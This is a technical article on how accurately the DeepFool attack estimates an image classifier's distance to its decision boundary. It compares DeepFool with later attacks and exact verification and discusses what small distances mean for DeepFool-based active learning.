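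To correct the angle, we can take the tangent to the ellipse at the point where DeepFool stopped and find the point on this line closest to the original input. That point is $(1.640, 0.579)$. The perturbation leading to it has length 0.554, which is less than the true distance, so it can't reach the ellipse, and the score there is still 0.030. One more DeepFool step reaches the ellipse and brings the total length to 0.559, which is 0.3% too long.

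### Overshoot and wrong direction in real networks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, a group that includes one of DeepFool's inventors, checked both properties on image classifiers. They took DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, and multiplied them by a factor γ to shrink them. The share that still changed the class fell sharply only at a γ of around 0.9. If the perturbations had ended on the boundary, almost none would have changed the class at any γ below 1. The usual 2% scaling would explain a drop at 0.98, and the rest comes from steps that land beyond the boundary, as in the circle example from $(0.5, 0)$.

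To test the angle, they computed the cosine between each perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which is 1 when the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. The cosine averaged 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 for the ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a WRN-28-10, a larger network. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of about 82 degrees from the gradient, so DeepFool's perturbations on the ResNet-18 are almost parallel to the boundary where they reach it. This is still better than chance, since two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

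A *line search* along the perturbation removes overshoot with little compute, using only forward passes to look for the point where the class changes. On four CIFAR-10 networks, it shortened DeepFool's median perturbation by 15% to 19%. On the one network without special training, the median fell from 0.19 to 0.16, but the group's improved method reached 0.09 with the same line search. Most of the excess on that network came from the perturbation's direction, which a line search can't correct.

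### SuperDeepFool

The improved method, SuperDeepFool, applies the repair from the ellipse example:

1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the class changes. Call the result $\tilde{x}$.
2. At $\tilde{x}$, compute $w$, the gradient of the new class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit.
3. Move to $x_0 + \dfrac{(\tilde{x} - x_0) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w$, where $x_0$ is the original input.
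4. If the network predicts the original class there, go back to step 1 from that point. Otherwise stop.

Step 3 treats the boundary as a hyperplane through $\tilde{x}$ perpendicular to $w$, and takes the shortest path from $x_0$ to it. This multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to $w$, so the step shortens the perturbation unless it is already parallel to $w$.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also varied the number of DeepFool steps before each projection and the number of projections that follow. On CIFAR-10, plain DeepFool had a median perturbation norm of 0.15 and needed 14 gradient computations per image. One step followed by one projection gave 0.13 with 22 gradients, three steps and one projection gave 0.11 with 30, and running DeepFool until the class changed before each projection gave 0.10 with 32. Three projections after each step did worse than one (0.14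 against 0.13). They guess that repeated projections undo the progress toward the boundary.

The exact condition in their convergence result for plain DeepFool is $\varepsilon < (\zeta/\beta)^2$, where ε is the radius of a ball around the input that contains a boundary point, β is again the fastest change of the gradient per unit of distance, and ζ is the gradient's shortest length in the ball. For the ellipse, β is 8 and ζ is about 5.2, so ε must be below 0.43. The boundary is 0.558 away, so the ellipse does not meet the condition, but DeepFool still converges.

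The condition also compares a distance with the square of a distance, so it depends on the units. Measuring the ellipse in units half as large would double ε and quadruple the limit, and the same example would then satisfy the condition. The inequality in the previous section gives a more natural requirement that doesn't depend on the units. Once a step is shorter than $2\zeta/\beta$, each later step is shorter than the one before it, as long as the gradient's norm stays above ζ.

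### Comparison with later attacks

Since 2016 researchers have built several other attacks that look for the shortest class-changing perturbation:

- The *Carlini–Wagner attack* follows the same plan as Szegedy's method, with the logit gap as the penalty for not changing the class.
- *DDN* (decoupling direction and norm) takes gradient steps on a sphere around the input. It shrinks the sphere when the class has changed and enlarges it when the class hasn't.
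- *FMN* extends DDN to other norms.
- *FAB* linearises the classifier as DeepFool does, but keeps pulling the perturbed point back toward the original.
- *ALMA* adjusts the penalty weight during a single run, using a technique from constrained optimisation, the augmented Lagrangian.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks on CIFAR-10, using a WRN-28-10, and on ImageNet, using two ResNet-50s. One ResNet-50 had ordinary training and the other had *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to classify perturbed images correctly. The table gives the median ℓ2 norms of the perturbations, with gradient computations per image in brackets.

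| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

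DeepFool's median is 2.9 times the best attack's on CIFAR-10, 3.4 times on ImageNet and 1.7 times on the adversarially trained network. DeepFool overestimates the distance by at least these factors, since the best attack also gives only an upper bound. The 2.9 is uncertain, because DeepFool's median on an ordinary WRN-28-10 is 0.19 in the paper's line-search experiment, instead of 0.26. But even 0.19 is about twice what the other attacks find.

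Researchers who propose an attack have an interest in its winning, so an independent ranking would be useful. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, not including SuperDeepFool, with default settings and a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each attack by how close its perturbations came in size to the shortest that any attack found for each image. This group isn't fully neutral either, since Rony co-developed DDN, which ranked first for the ℓ2 norm.

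The score compares how far an attack's perturbations fall short of the largest distance on record with how far the shortest known perturbations do. An attack that matches the shortest known perturbation on every image scores 100%, but a score of 67% does not mean that the perturbations are 1.5 times as long as necessary. Suppose the largest distance is 1 and a typical image lies 0.2 from the boundary. An attack that finds 0.46 for that image gets $(1 - 0.46)/(1 - 0.2)$, or about 67%, although its perturbation is more than twice as long as necessary.

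The table gives the ℓ2 scores on five CIFAR-10 networks for DeepFool and DDN, both as implemented in the Foolbox library.

| Network | DeepFool | DDN |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2% | 98.0% |
| Certified defence | 57.6% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training, confidence-calibrated | 27.1% | 97.9% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 0.9% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 50.0% | 96.6% |

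DeepFool's average of 40.6% put it among the five worst ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, but it needed much less computation. On the undefended network, it took 80 backward passes per image and finished in 21 seconds, compared with 1,000 passes and 262 seconds for DDN. Someone who has to score a large pool in every round of active learning may reasonably accept a worse estimate to save that time.

### How far is the best attack from the truth?

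All these comparisons are between upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. Knowing the actual distance also requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no perturbation shorter than some length changes the class.

For small networks, formal verification can find the true minimum distance to the boundary. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a program called Reluplex. Given a network of rectified linear units, an input and a distance δ, Reluplex either proves that no input within δ of the original gets a different label or returns one that does. Repeating this with ever closer values of δ gave the true minimum to within 0.001 in their experiments.

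Reluplex searched for the smallest perturbations on a network with 72 hidden units and 97% accuracy on MNIST, for ten digits and all nine wrong labels for each. In the ℓ∞ norm, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were on average about 12% from the optimum. But Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 searches, and those tended to have short distances. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's best result. The attack had settled in a local minimum, often because the gradient at first led away from the best solution, and restarting from random points didn't help much.

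*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) also compares attacks with exact distances, using small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The shortest perturbation found by any of seven attacks was on average only 2.04% to 4.65% longer than the exact distance. The paper also proves that, for networks of rectified linear units, deciding whether a perturbation of a given size can change the class is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems efficiently in the worst case, so exact distances for large networks are unlikely to become quick to compute.

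Brau and colleagues came closest to comparing DeepFool's distances with the true ones. As a reference, they used a slow penalty method that ran up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 12 penalty weights. The distances it finds are still upper bounds on the true distances, but they are tight compared with those from the other attacks.

| Data and network | DeepFool, mean distance | Reference, mean distance | Excess |
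|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.707 | 1.325 | 29% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), LeNet | 0.549 | 0.416 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 0.723 | 0.493 | 47% |
| German traffic signs, MicronNet | 3.137 | 2.620 | 20% |

An excess of 20% to 47% is much smaller than the factors of two or three above. Network size may explain part of the difference, since most of these networks are small and the angle measurements also showed DeepFool doing much better on LeNet than on larger networks. Also, a mean and a median are not directly comparable.

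### A guarantee close to the boundary

Brau and colleagues also proved a lower bound that takes only a few passes through the network. Their method computes the gradient once, at the original input, and follows that direction in a straight line until it hits the boundary. On the ellipse this gives 0.571, slightly worse than DeepFool's 0.566. Let $t(x)$ be the length of this line and $d(x)$ the true distance. For a smooth boundary and any ρ between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2, there is a distance σ such that every input closer than σ to the boundary satisfies

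$$\frac{t(x)}{\rho} \le d(x) \le t(x).$$

The estimate is more accurate close to the boundary because the gradient at $x$ points in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and a small patch of the boundary is nearly flat. With ρ ≈ 1.461, the value that gives the largest provable σ, a line of length 0.10 means the true distance is between 0.068 and 0.10.

It is hard to know σ. For ρ ≈ 1.461, the provable value is about 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the largest curvature (the norm of the matrix of second derivatives). For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured an average curvature of 74 times the gradient length. Using that average as a rough substitute gives a σ of about 0.002, which is 2% of the median distance they found. The theorem's worst-case values would make σ even smaller. For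 their adversarially trained network, the ratio of curvature to gradient length was 1.66, which gives a σ of about 0.08.

Brau and colleagues therefore estimated σ from data, by looking for the image closest to the boundary that broke the inequality. For ρ ≈ 1.461 they got 0.59 on MNIST and 0.58 on the traffic signs, but 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, where the average image lies about four to five times farther from the boundary than σ. When they then attacked the images within the estimated σ, one image in each of those two datasets had a class-changing perturbation shorter than the lower bound, so estimating σ from a sample does not guarantee that the bound holds.

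The theorem applies to the straight-line method but not to DeepFool, whose later steps change direction. Far from the boundary, those steps help, and DeepFool was more accurate than the straight-line method on every dataset except MNIST.

### When the search breaks down

In the cases so far, DeepFool overestimated the distance to the boundary by a moderate factor. Sometimes its output is almost unrelated to that distance.

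DeepFool divides by the gradient length, so its step is far too long when the gradient is far too small. In AttackBench, it scored 0.9% on a network defended by k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. This makes the logits jump, so the gradient at a point is a poor guide to where the boundary is. DeepFool still changed the class of every image, so the problem did not show in its success rate. Two of the three versions of FAB, which also relies on linearisation, scored below 2% on this network. DDN still scored 83.2%, probably because it divides the gradient by its own length and chooses the step size separately. Cinà and colleagues point out that nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient in some such way.

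DeepFool also overestimated the distance on an MNIST network trained to be provably robust. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a median norm of 5.31 for DeepFool, equivalent to changing every pixel by 19% of the range from black to white, and 1.26 for ALMA. SuperDeepFool's projection step removed most of DeepFool's error, lowering the median to 1.37 with 52 gradients per image, compared with DeepFool's 43.

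DeepFool failed to change the class of 6.6% of the images on that MNIST network, and of 0.9% on the ordinary ImageNet network. The success rate also depends on the implementation. On AttackBench's undefended network, it was 100% for the Foolbox library, 96.3% for the original code and 78.1% for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library. The toolbox's version used all 2,000 passes in its budget, while the original code took 28. If the search hits a limit before the class changes, the perturbation is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true distance and may be shorter than it. In active learning, a sample could then look close to the boundary only because DeepFool never reached it.

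Clipping a perturbed image to valid pixel values shortens the perturbation and can move the image back into its original class. Take a linear classifier with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -1$, an input $(0.2, 0.9)$, and values that must stay between 0 and 1. DeepFool's perturbation has length 0.64 and ends at $(-0.184, 0.388)$. Clipping moves the end point to $(0, 0.388)$ and cuts the length to 0.55, but the score $w \cdot x + b$ there is 0.552, so the input is back in its original class. The nearest valid point on the boundary is $(0, 0.25)$, at a distance of 0.68. That is the relevant distance for an attacker who needs a valid image, while 0.64 is the correct distance in the whole input space. The clipped length of 0.55 is wrong for both purposes.

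### Does DeepFool put samples in the right order?

Active learning with DeepFool selects the samples with the smallest estimated distances, so the distances themselves don't have to be correct. If DeepFool overestimated every distance by a factor of three, the selected samples would be the same as with exact distances. The 2% scaling at the end doesn't affect the selection either, because it increases every norm by the same proportion.

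DeepFool can put samples in the wrong order when its relative error varies between them. If every norm is between 1 and $R$ times the true distance, DeepFool correctly orders any two samples whose distances differ by more than a factor of $R$, because the nearer sample's norm is still less than the farther sample's true distance. It can misorder samples whose distances are closer than that. For example, if the true distances are 0.10 and 0.12, overestimates of 50% and 20% give norms of 0.150 and 0.144, which reverses the order.

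The comparisons above report averages, medians and success rates, but no rank correlation between DeepFool's norms and the true distances. The closest available result is from Marro and Lombardi, who used a pool of seven attacks to predict the exact distances with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. That is encouraging, but it describes the seven attacks combined, on small networks. R² also depends mostly on the samples with unusually large or small distances, so it can be high even when the closest few hundred samples are poorly ordered.

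DeepFool's errors may be larger on some images than on others. Carlini and colleagues found that when the Carlini–Wagner attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for others too. For one image of a 9, the true minimum distances were 21% to 47% shorter than those the attack found. If DeepFool's errors also cluster on particular images, taking the minimum over all the classes won't average them out. Overshoot probably varies between images as well, since it depends on where the last step lands. A line search would remove that part of the error with a few forward passes per image.

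DeepFool's errors are all overestimates, as long as the perturbation changes the predicted class. If the largest norm in a selected batch is 0.05, every sample in the batch is therefore within 0.05 of the boundary. However, a sample that lies 0.04 from the boundary but gets a norm of 0.12 is left out of the batch and stays unlabelled, and nobody has measured how many such samples there are.

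## What does a small distance say about a sample?

Even if DeepFool ranked every sample correctly by distance to the decision boundary, labelling the nearest ones would help only if samples near the boundary also tend to be uncertain, hard or informative. The evidence is different for each of these properties, and none of them always accompanies a small distance.

### The current model's boundary

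The distance is to the boundary of the current model, which was trained on the labels collected so far. The true boundary between the classes may be somewhere else.

In the earlier example of a line of 1,000 points, suppose the learner has labelled point 100 as class 0 and point 900 as class 1. The switch can fall in 800 places, and a model that fits both labels may put its threshold in any of them, say after point 120. Point 120 is then next to the model's boundary, but its label will almost certainly be 0, which rules out only 20 of the 800 places. Point 500 is far from the boundary, but either label would rule out half of the places. Halving avoids this problem because its guess is always in the middle of the places that remain possible, but ordinary training does not make a deep network put its boundary there.

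Training several models on the same data shows which samples have a class the labels don't determine, because the models will disagree on them. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) reports such a comparison for language models fine-tuned independently on tasks such as detecting paraphrases. Closeness to the boundary alone generally tracked the models' disagreement less well than measures that also included how much the prediction varies near the sample.

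### Confident answers near the boundary

A classifier's *confidence* is the highest probability it gives to any class. On the decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so the confidence there is at most 50%. How quickly confidence rises with distance from the boundary depends on how steeply the logits change.

Suppose a network classifies an image into one of two classes with a logit margin of 10, and the image lies 0.1 from the decision boundary, about the median distance that the best attacks found on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The network's confidence is 99.995%. If the margin shrinks evenly along the shortest path to the boundary, the confidence is still 99.3% halfway there and falls below 90% only within 0.022 of the boundary. A second image with the same margin, and therefore the same confidence, might lie 0.5 from the boundary, five times as far.

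A network can also be very sure of a wrong answer just past the boundary. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates this with one image and an attack of increasing strength. Several measures of the network's uncertainty peaked around the strength at which the prediction changed, then fell as stronger perturbations made the network confident in the wrong class.

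### Do small distances find mistakes?

A network's high confidence may be misplaced when the image lies close to the decision boundary. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lay significantly closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, although the network usually gave both groups high confidence.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, turned this into a way to search for mistakes. They rescaled each network's confidence to match its accuracy as closely as possible, so that about 10 of every 100 predictions at 90% confidence should be wrong. They then measured how large a perturbation each image needed, fitted a curve for the typical size at each level of confidence, and labelled the images that fell furthest below the curve. This search found mistakes at a higher rate than the confidence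 implied, so the distance held information that the confidence lacked.

A perturbation can also correct a wrong prediction, and Bennette and colleagues counted those cases too. A small distance can therefore mean that a slight change to the sample would make a correct prediction wrong or that it would fix a wrong one, and the distance alone doesn't show which.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, got a much less encouraging result with a related signal. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or some blur, and scored how stable the prediction was. On clean images, this score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting mistakes in every family of models they tested, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation for one family of convolutional networks.

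Kalita and Singh also proved a bound that explains why the score adds so little. A change to the image can flip the prediction only if it moves the logit vector by at least the logit margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Stability can therefore add information beyond the margin only if the logits of wrong predictions move more than those of correct predictions with the same margin. In their test, the size of the movement separated wrong from correct predictions with a score of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The signal did help when the images were noisy or attacked.

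These changes were mild and general, while DeepFool searches for the most damaging direction, so the result may not apply to DeepFool. It still shows that a distance has to outperform a score that takes one forward pass to compute, and that fragility can be useless for predicting error once the margin is known, even if the link between them seems intuitive.

### When the logit margin gives the same ranking

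Selection depends only on the order of the samples, so running DeepFool is unnecessary if ranking them by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input distance.

For two classes, the logit margin equals the input distance multiplied by the average rate at which the margin shrinks along the shortest path to the boundary. Ranking samples by margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance if that rate is the same for every sample, but the orders can differ if the rate varies, as in the example of the two images with a margin of 10.

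In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a model *margin-consistent* if ranking samples by input distance gives the same order as ranking them by logit margin. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance, some cut-off on the logit margin separates the samples within that distance of the boundary from the rest.

They then measured how close real models come to this. All the models had adversarial training or a similar defence, and most came from RobustBench, a public collection of such models. They estimated input distances with the FAB attack and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of samples, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

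| Data and norm of the distance | Models | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, two exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

A τ of 0.75 means that the logit margin and the estimated distance put 87.5% of image pairs in the same order. For the worst exception, with a τ of 0.28, they do so for 64%. A logit-margin cut-off that caught 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary also flagged 12% to 33% of the more distant images on the consistent CIFAR models, and about 83% on the two exceptions.

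Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to enlarge the input distance directly. Perhaps such training moves the boundary without changing the logits to match, though the group didn't test this. A small extra network, trained on 5,000 examples with measured distances, could still learn to predict the distance from the model's internal features. It raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one exception and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

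A model's robustness did not predict how consistently its logit margins ranked samples by distance to the decision boundary. Limiting how fast the logits can change doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking either. If the margin can grow by at most 10 per unit of distance, a sample at distance 0.1 can have a margin of up to 1, and one at distance 0.2 a margin of up to 2. Their margins could then be 0.9 and 0.5, so the closer sample would have the larger margin.

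There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to active learning. First, the study excluded ordinarily trained networks, the kind usually used in active learning, on the grounds that nearly every sample lies close to their decision boundaries. Second, τ is computed over the whole test set, so, like R², it can be high even when the samples closest to the boundary are poorly ordered.

### Distance in feature space

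The last layer of most classifiers is linear. Everything before it turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, its *features*, and the logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$. In the space of features, the boundaries between classes are therefore flat, and the projection formula gives the distance exactly. If $i$ is the predicted class, the distance is

$$\min_{j \neq i} \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert_2}.$$

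Computing the feature-space distance takes one forward pass and no search. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, this distance is the logit margin divided by a constant. Ngnawé and colleagues found this nearly true in practice. Using the exact formula instead of the logit margin changed τ by at most 0.04.

Unlike the input distance, the feature-space distance is closely tied to the confidence, because both come from the same logits. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) gives bounds for a vision transformer image classifier. An image within 0.42 of the nearest feature-space boundary gets a confidence of at most 60%, and one farther away than 5.07 gets at least 90%. The average distance was 5. For that model, ranking images by feature-space distance would give much the same order as ranking them by confidence.

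The feature-space distance measures how far the features would have to move to reach the boundary, but not how much the image would have to change to move them that far. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency appears when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. In their robust models, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example correlated with the distance between their features. In an ordinary network, a tiny change to the image can move the features a long way, which is why adversarial examples work.

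They also warn that long training may weaken the link. If training continues well past zero training error, the features of all samples in a class tend to collapse toward a single point, and their distances to the boundary become more similar. This could affect active learning, which often involves training large networks on small labelled sets, although the collapse is never quite complete in practice.

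### How distances change during training

After every epoch (one pass through the training data), Mickisch and colleagues measured the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances from 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images to the decision boundary. They report that the same pattern held for convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they published results only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

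Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. After the first epoch the average distance jumped, and from then on it fell. It kept falling late in training, when the error rates hardly changed. Training and test images had about the same distances, although attackers who want to identify training samples often expect those to lie farther away. (*XposedMIA* (2026) notes that the difference can run in either direction.)

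Adversarial training, which replaced half of each batch with adversarial images, changed the pattern. The average distance on Fashion-MNIST stayed fairly high and fell only slightly. On MNIST it rose over time and ended at nearly twice the level of ordinary training. The group made the adversarial images with an ℓ∞ attack, but the ℓ2 distances grew as well.

The published distances are DeepFool norms, which are upper bounds on the true distance, so part of their fall during training could come from DeepFool becoming more accurate. The norms at the end of training still show that the images finish close to the boundary. An active learner can't compare norms from different rounds. A norm of 0.2 may be small for the first round's model but typical for the tenth's, so the learner has to rank the pool again each round.

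Misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones throughout both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues think this is because the training loss penalises mistakes, so each epoch pulls the boundary toward the misclassified training images until some of them cross it. Those images are then classified correctly but still lie close to the boundary. A small distance may therefore mark a sample that the model has only just learned.

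For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found the shortest class-changing perturbation, then repeatedly found the shortest one at right angles to all the earlier ones, for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. On the ordinary network, even the 50th perturbation was too small to notice by eye. The boundary is therefore close in many directions, not just in the direction of its nearest point.

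The training method affected distances much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Adversarial training increased distances and made the boundary flatter. However, *Not So Robust After All* (2023) reports that, after ℓ∞ adversarial training, a ResNet-18's average DeepFool distance was still smaller than the perturbations it was trained to resist.

### Distance and difficulty

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, compared the distance with a measure of how much of the network is needed to classify an image. At each layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar internal representations and took their most common class. The *prediction depth* is the first layer where this class matches the network's final answer and continues to match in all later layers. It ranges from the early layers for easy images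 to near the end of the network for hard ones.

They averaged depth and distance over 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, estimating distance with the formula DeepFool uses in its first iteration. The correlation was −0.69, so images that needed more layers tended to lie closer to the boundary. Images with greater depth were also misclassified more often, and their predicted class depended more on the random choices made in training. On average, a small distance therefore goes with difficulty and with the kind of uncertainty that more labels could resolve.

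The logit margin had a correlation of −0.70 with the same measure, so the distance did no better here. Averaging over 25 networks removes chance differences between them. An active learner usually has only one network, and the distance from a single network would probably track difficulty less closely.

Baldock and colleagues went on to separate several kinds of difficulty by comparing an image's depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was held out. The CIFAR-10 bird class gives examples:

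- *Easy* images, such as small garden birds, settle early in both cases.
- Images that *look like a different class*, such as birds in flight against a blue sky, settle early when held out, but nearly always on the wrong class, here airplane. They settle late when the network has to learn their label. Mislabelled images behave the same way.
- Images that are *ambiguous without their label*, such as ostriches, settle late when held out but early in training.
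- *Ambiguous* images, such as unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird, settle late in both cases.

A learner that labels the samples nearest the boundary will probably miss images like the flying birds. Pool images are held out from training, and those whose predictions settle early tend to lie far from the boundary, even when the model is confidently wrong and a label would correct it. Ambiguous images are likely to lie near the boundary, but their labels vary in value, since a rare kind of bird can teach the model something that a blurred photograph can't.

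### Directions that carry no meaning

A small distance can also come from a steep gradient in a direction unrelated to the classes. The border pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image, so training does not teach the network to ignore them or to use them sensibly. A perturbation that brightens these pixels may cross the decision boundary without making the digit look more like another one.

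This can change which sample ranks first. Suppose each input has two features and only the first is informative about the class. Sample A has a logit gap of 5 and a gradient of (1, 10), so its distance to the boundary is 0.50 under a linear approximation. Sample B has a gap of 1 and a gradient of (1, 1), so its distance is 0.71, and DeepFool would rank A first. If only the first feature may change, though, the distance is 5 for A and 1 for B.

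Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested how much such directions matter. They used 550 trained image classifiers from a 2020 competition, in eight groups, to check whether networks with larger average distances were also more accurate on new images. With ordinary input distances, they mostly were not. Kendall's τ between average distance and test accuracy had a mean of 0.24 and was negative in two of the eight groups.

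They then limited the search to the few directions along which the training images vary most, their *principal components*, using between three and eight for each dataset. If the rows of a matrix $P$ hold these directions, the one-step distance between classes $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$\frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert P\,(\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)) \rVert_2},$$

and a modified DeepFool repeats the step until the estimate settles. With this restriction, the average τ rose to 0.66, although in one group it fell from 0.36 to 0.23. In the one group where the researchers measured distances along successive sets of components, the boundary was much closer along middle-ranking directions than along the leading ones.

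The experiment suggests that the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary usually changes an image in ways that are rare among real images. The sample that DeepFool ranks nearest may therefore not resemble the other class at all. But the experiment ranks whole networks by their training samples, so it doesn't show that restricted distances would choose better samples to label.

### Wrong labels, outliers and faint images

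Some samples have small distances because something is wrong with them. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) created two such kinds of sample in *The Missing Margin*. They gave random wrong labels to 20% of the training images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, and in separate runs they replaced the same shares of images with random noise. They trained networks to fit nearly all the training data, including the corrupted samples, and measured distances with a slow optimiser that is more precise than DeepFool.

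Mislabeled images and noise images both lay significantly closer to the boundary than clean ones. An image of a 7 labeled 1 sits among other 7s, so a network that fits all the labels has to place a boundary between them. The wrong labels also reduced the distances of clean images and made the networks less accurate. The closeness of the noise images is harder to explain, because on MNIST they lay very far from every sample with a different label, which left room for a more distant boundary. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that training gains nothing by pushing the boundary away from such remote points. The noise images did little harm to accuracy on MNIST and some on CIFAR-10.

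Wrong labels are the greater danger for active learning. If the oracle mislabels a sample and the network fits the mistake, nearby pool samples will probably get smaller distances, and the next round may select more samples from the same region. It is less clear that the result for noise carries over, because Theunissen and colleagues measured images the network had trained on, whereas pool images have never been labeled. If it does, junk in the pool will look informative, but labeling it will improve the model very little.

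Low contrast can also shorten the distance. In a network of rectified linear units without bias terms, multiplying an image by a positive number $c$ multiplies every logit by $c$, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. If $x + r$ lies on the boundary, so does $cx + cr$, so halving an image's contrast halves its distance, even though it shows the same object. This is only a tendency in real networks, which have bias terms and in many cases rescale their activations. A learner that ranks images by the norm of the perturbation alone will therefore tend to favour faint ones. Dividing that norm by the norm of the image, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did in their 2016 measurements, removes the effect exactly in networks without bias terms.

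## How does DeepFool Active Learning choose and use samples?

DeepFool Active Learning (DFAL) uses the norm of each sample's DeepFool perturbation to choose which samples the oracle labels. It then adds the perturbation to each labelled sample to create a second training sample, which the oracle does not need to label. Ducoffe and Precioso tested the method on convolutional image classifiers.

### One round of the algorithm

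DFAL follows the usual active learning loop, and each round has these steps:

1. Train the network on the current labelled set.
2. Draw $K$ candidates at random from the pool.
3. Run DeepFool on each candidate $x_i$ to get a perturbation $r_i$.
4. Sort the candidates by the norm of $r_i$, smallest first.
5. Send the first $n$ candidates to the oracle.
6. Add each of these samples $x_j$ to the labelled set, along with its *adversarial copy* $x_j + r_j$. Both get the label that the oracle gave $x_j$.
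7. Remove the $n$ samples from the pool.

The oracle labels only the original samples, but their adversarial copies also join the training set, so a query of 10 samples adds 20. In one MNIST experiment, 1,210 labels produced a training set of 2,410 samples.

The random draw in step 2 saves computation, but the batch then holds the candidates nearest the decision boundary, which may not be the nearest samples in the pool. If 10,000 candidates are drawn from a pool of 50,000, each round leaves out about 80% of the samples closest to the boundary. The omitted samples stay in the pool for later rounds.

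If DeepFool changes the class, the network predicts different classes for a sample and its copy, so it is wrong about at least one of them whatever label the oracle returns. When the network already classifies the sample correctly, training on that sample alone would change the network very little, but the copy adds an error for training to correct.

Ducoffe and Precioso justify using the copies on grounds of robustness. They cite theoretical work in which networks trained with randomness, such as dropout, generalise well if their average sensitivity to adversarial examples is bounded. Training on the most fragile samples and their copies should lower that sensitivity, though this argument only motivates DFAL and does not prove that it works.

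### Why not the Carlini–Wagner attack?

Ducoffe and Precioso looked for an attack that is hard to defend against, reasoning that it would give information about the boundary in more cases. They considered the Carlini–Wagner attack one of the hardest, but rejected it because it has several settings to tune. They chose DeepFool, which also needs no target class. With many classes, nobody knows in advance which one is nearest, and computing a perturbation for every class would take too long.

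They also described DeepFool as competitive with the best attacks, but newer attacks find perturbations two to three times shorter on ordinary networks. Their argument that DeepFool needs little computation has held up much better, since the Carlini–Wagner attack needs thousands of times as many gradients. SuperDeepFool gives much better distance estimates with less than twice as many gradients as DeepFool, so it is the more natural choice today.

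### What a round costs

At 30 gradients per candidate, DeepFool computes 300,000 gradients for 10,000 candidates, against 10,000 forward passes for the logit margin.

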